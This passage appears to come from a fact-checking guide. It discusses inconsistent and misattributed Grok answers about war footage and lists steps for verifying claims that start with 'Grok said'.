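ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) found that Grok's answers can change with the language of the question, so a correction in English may not help somebody who asks in Arabic.

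Chuai, Zhang and colleagues explain that X alerts some of its top note writers only after enough users have requested a note on the same post.

### When somebody posts "Grok said"

A reader can check most such claims in a few minutes. These steps also come from reasoning, and nobody has measured how many errors they would catch.

1. Find the reply on X and note its date. Grok may have given a different answer since.
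2. Open whatever the reply cites. For a photograph, look for a page that shows the same picture. Grok supported its Peshawar answer with a link to a 2014 NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the Minab video.
3. If there is a Community Note, check whether it is on display or only proposed, and open its links as well.
4. Don't use another Grok answer to settle the matter. On 1 March, asking again could have produced Peshawar, Kabul or Minab, and Grok repeated the Kabul answer in several replies.
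5. If the sources don't settle it, treat the date or place as unverified. If they do, reply with the finding and a link to the original record, and leave the screenshot out.
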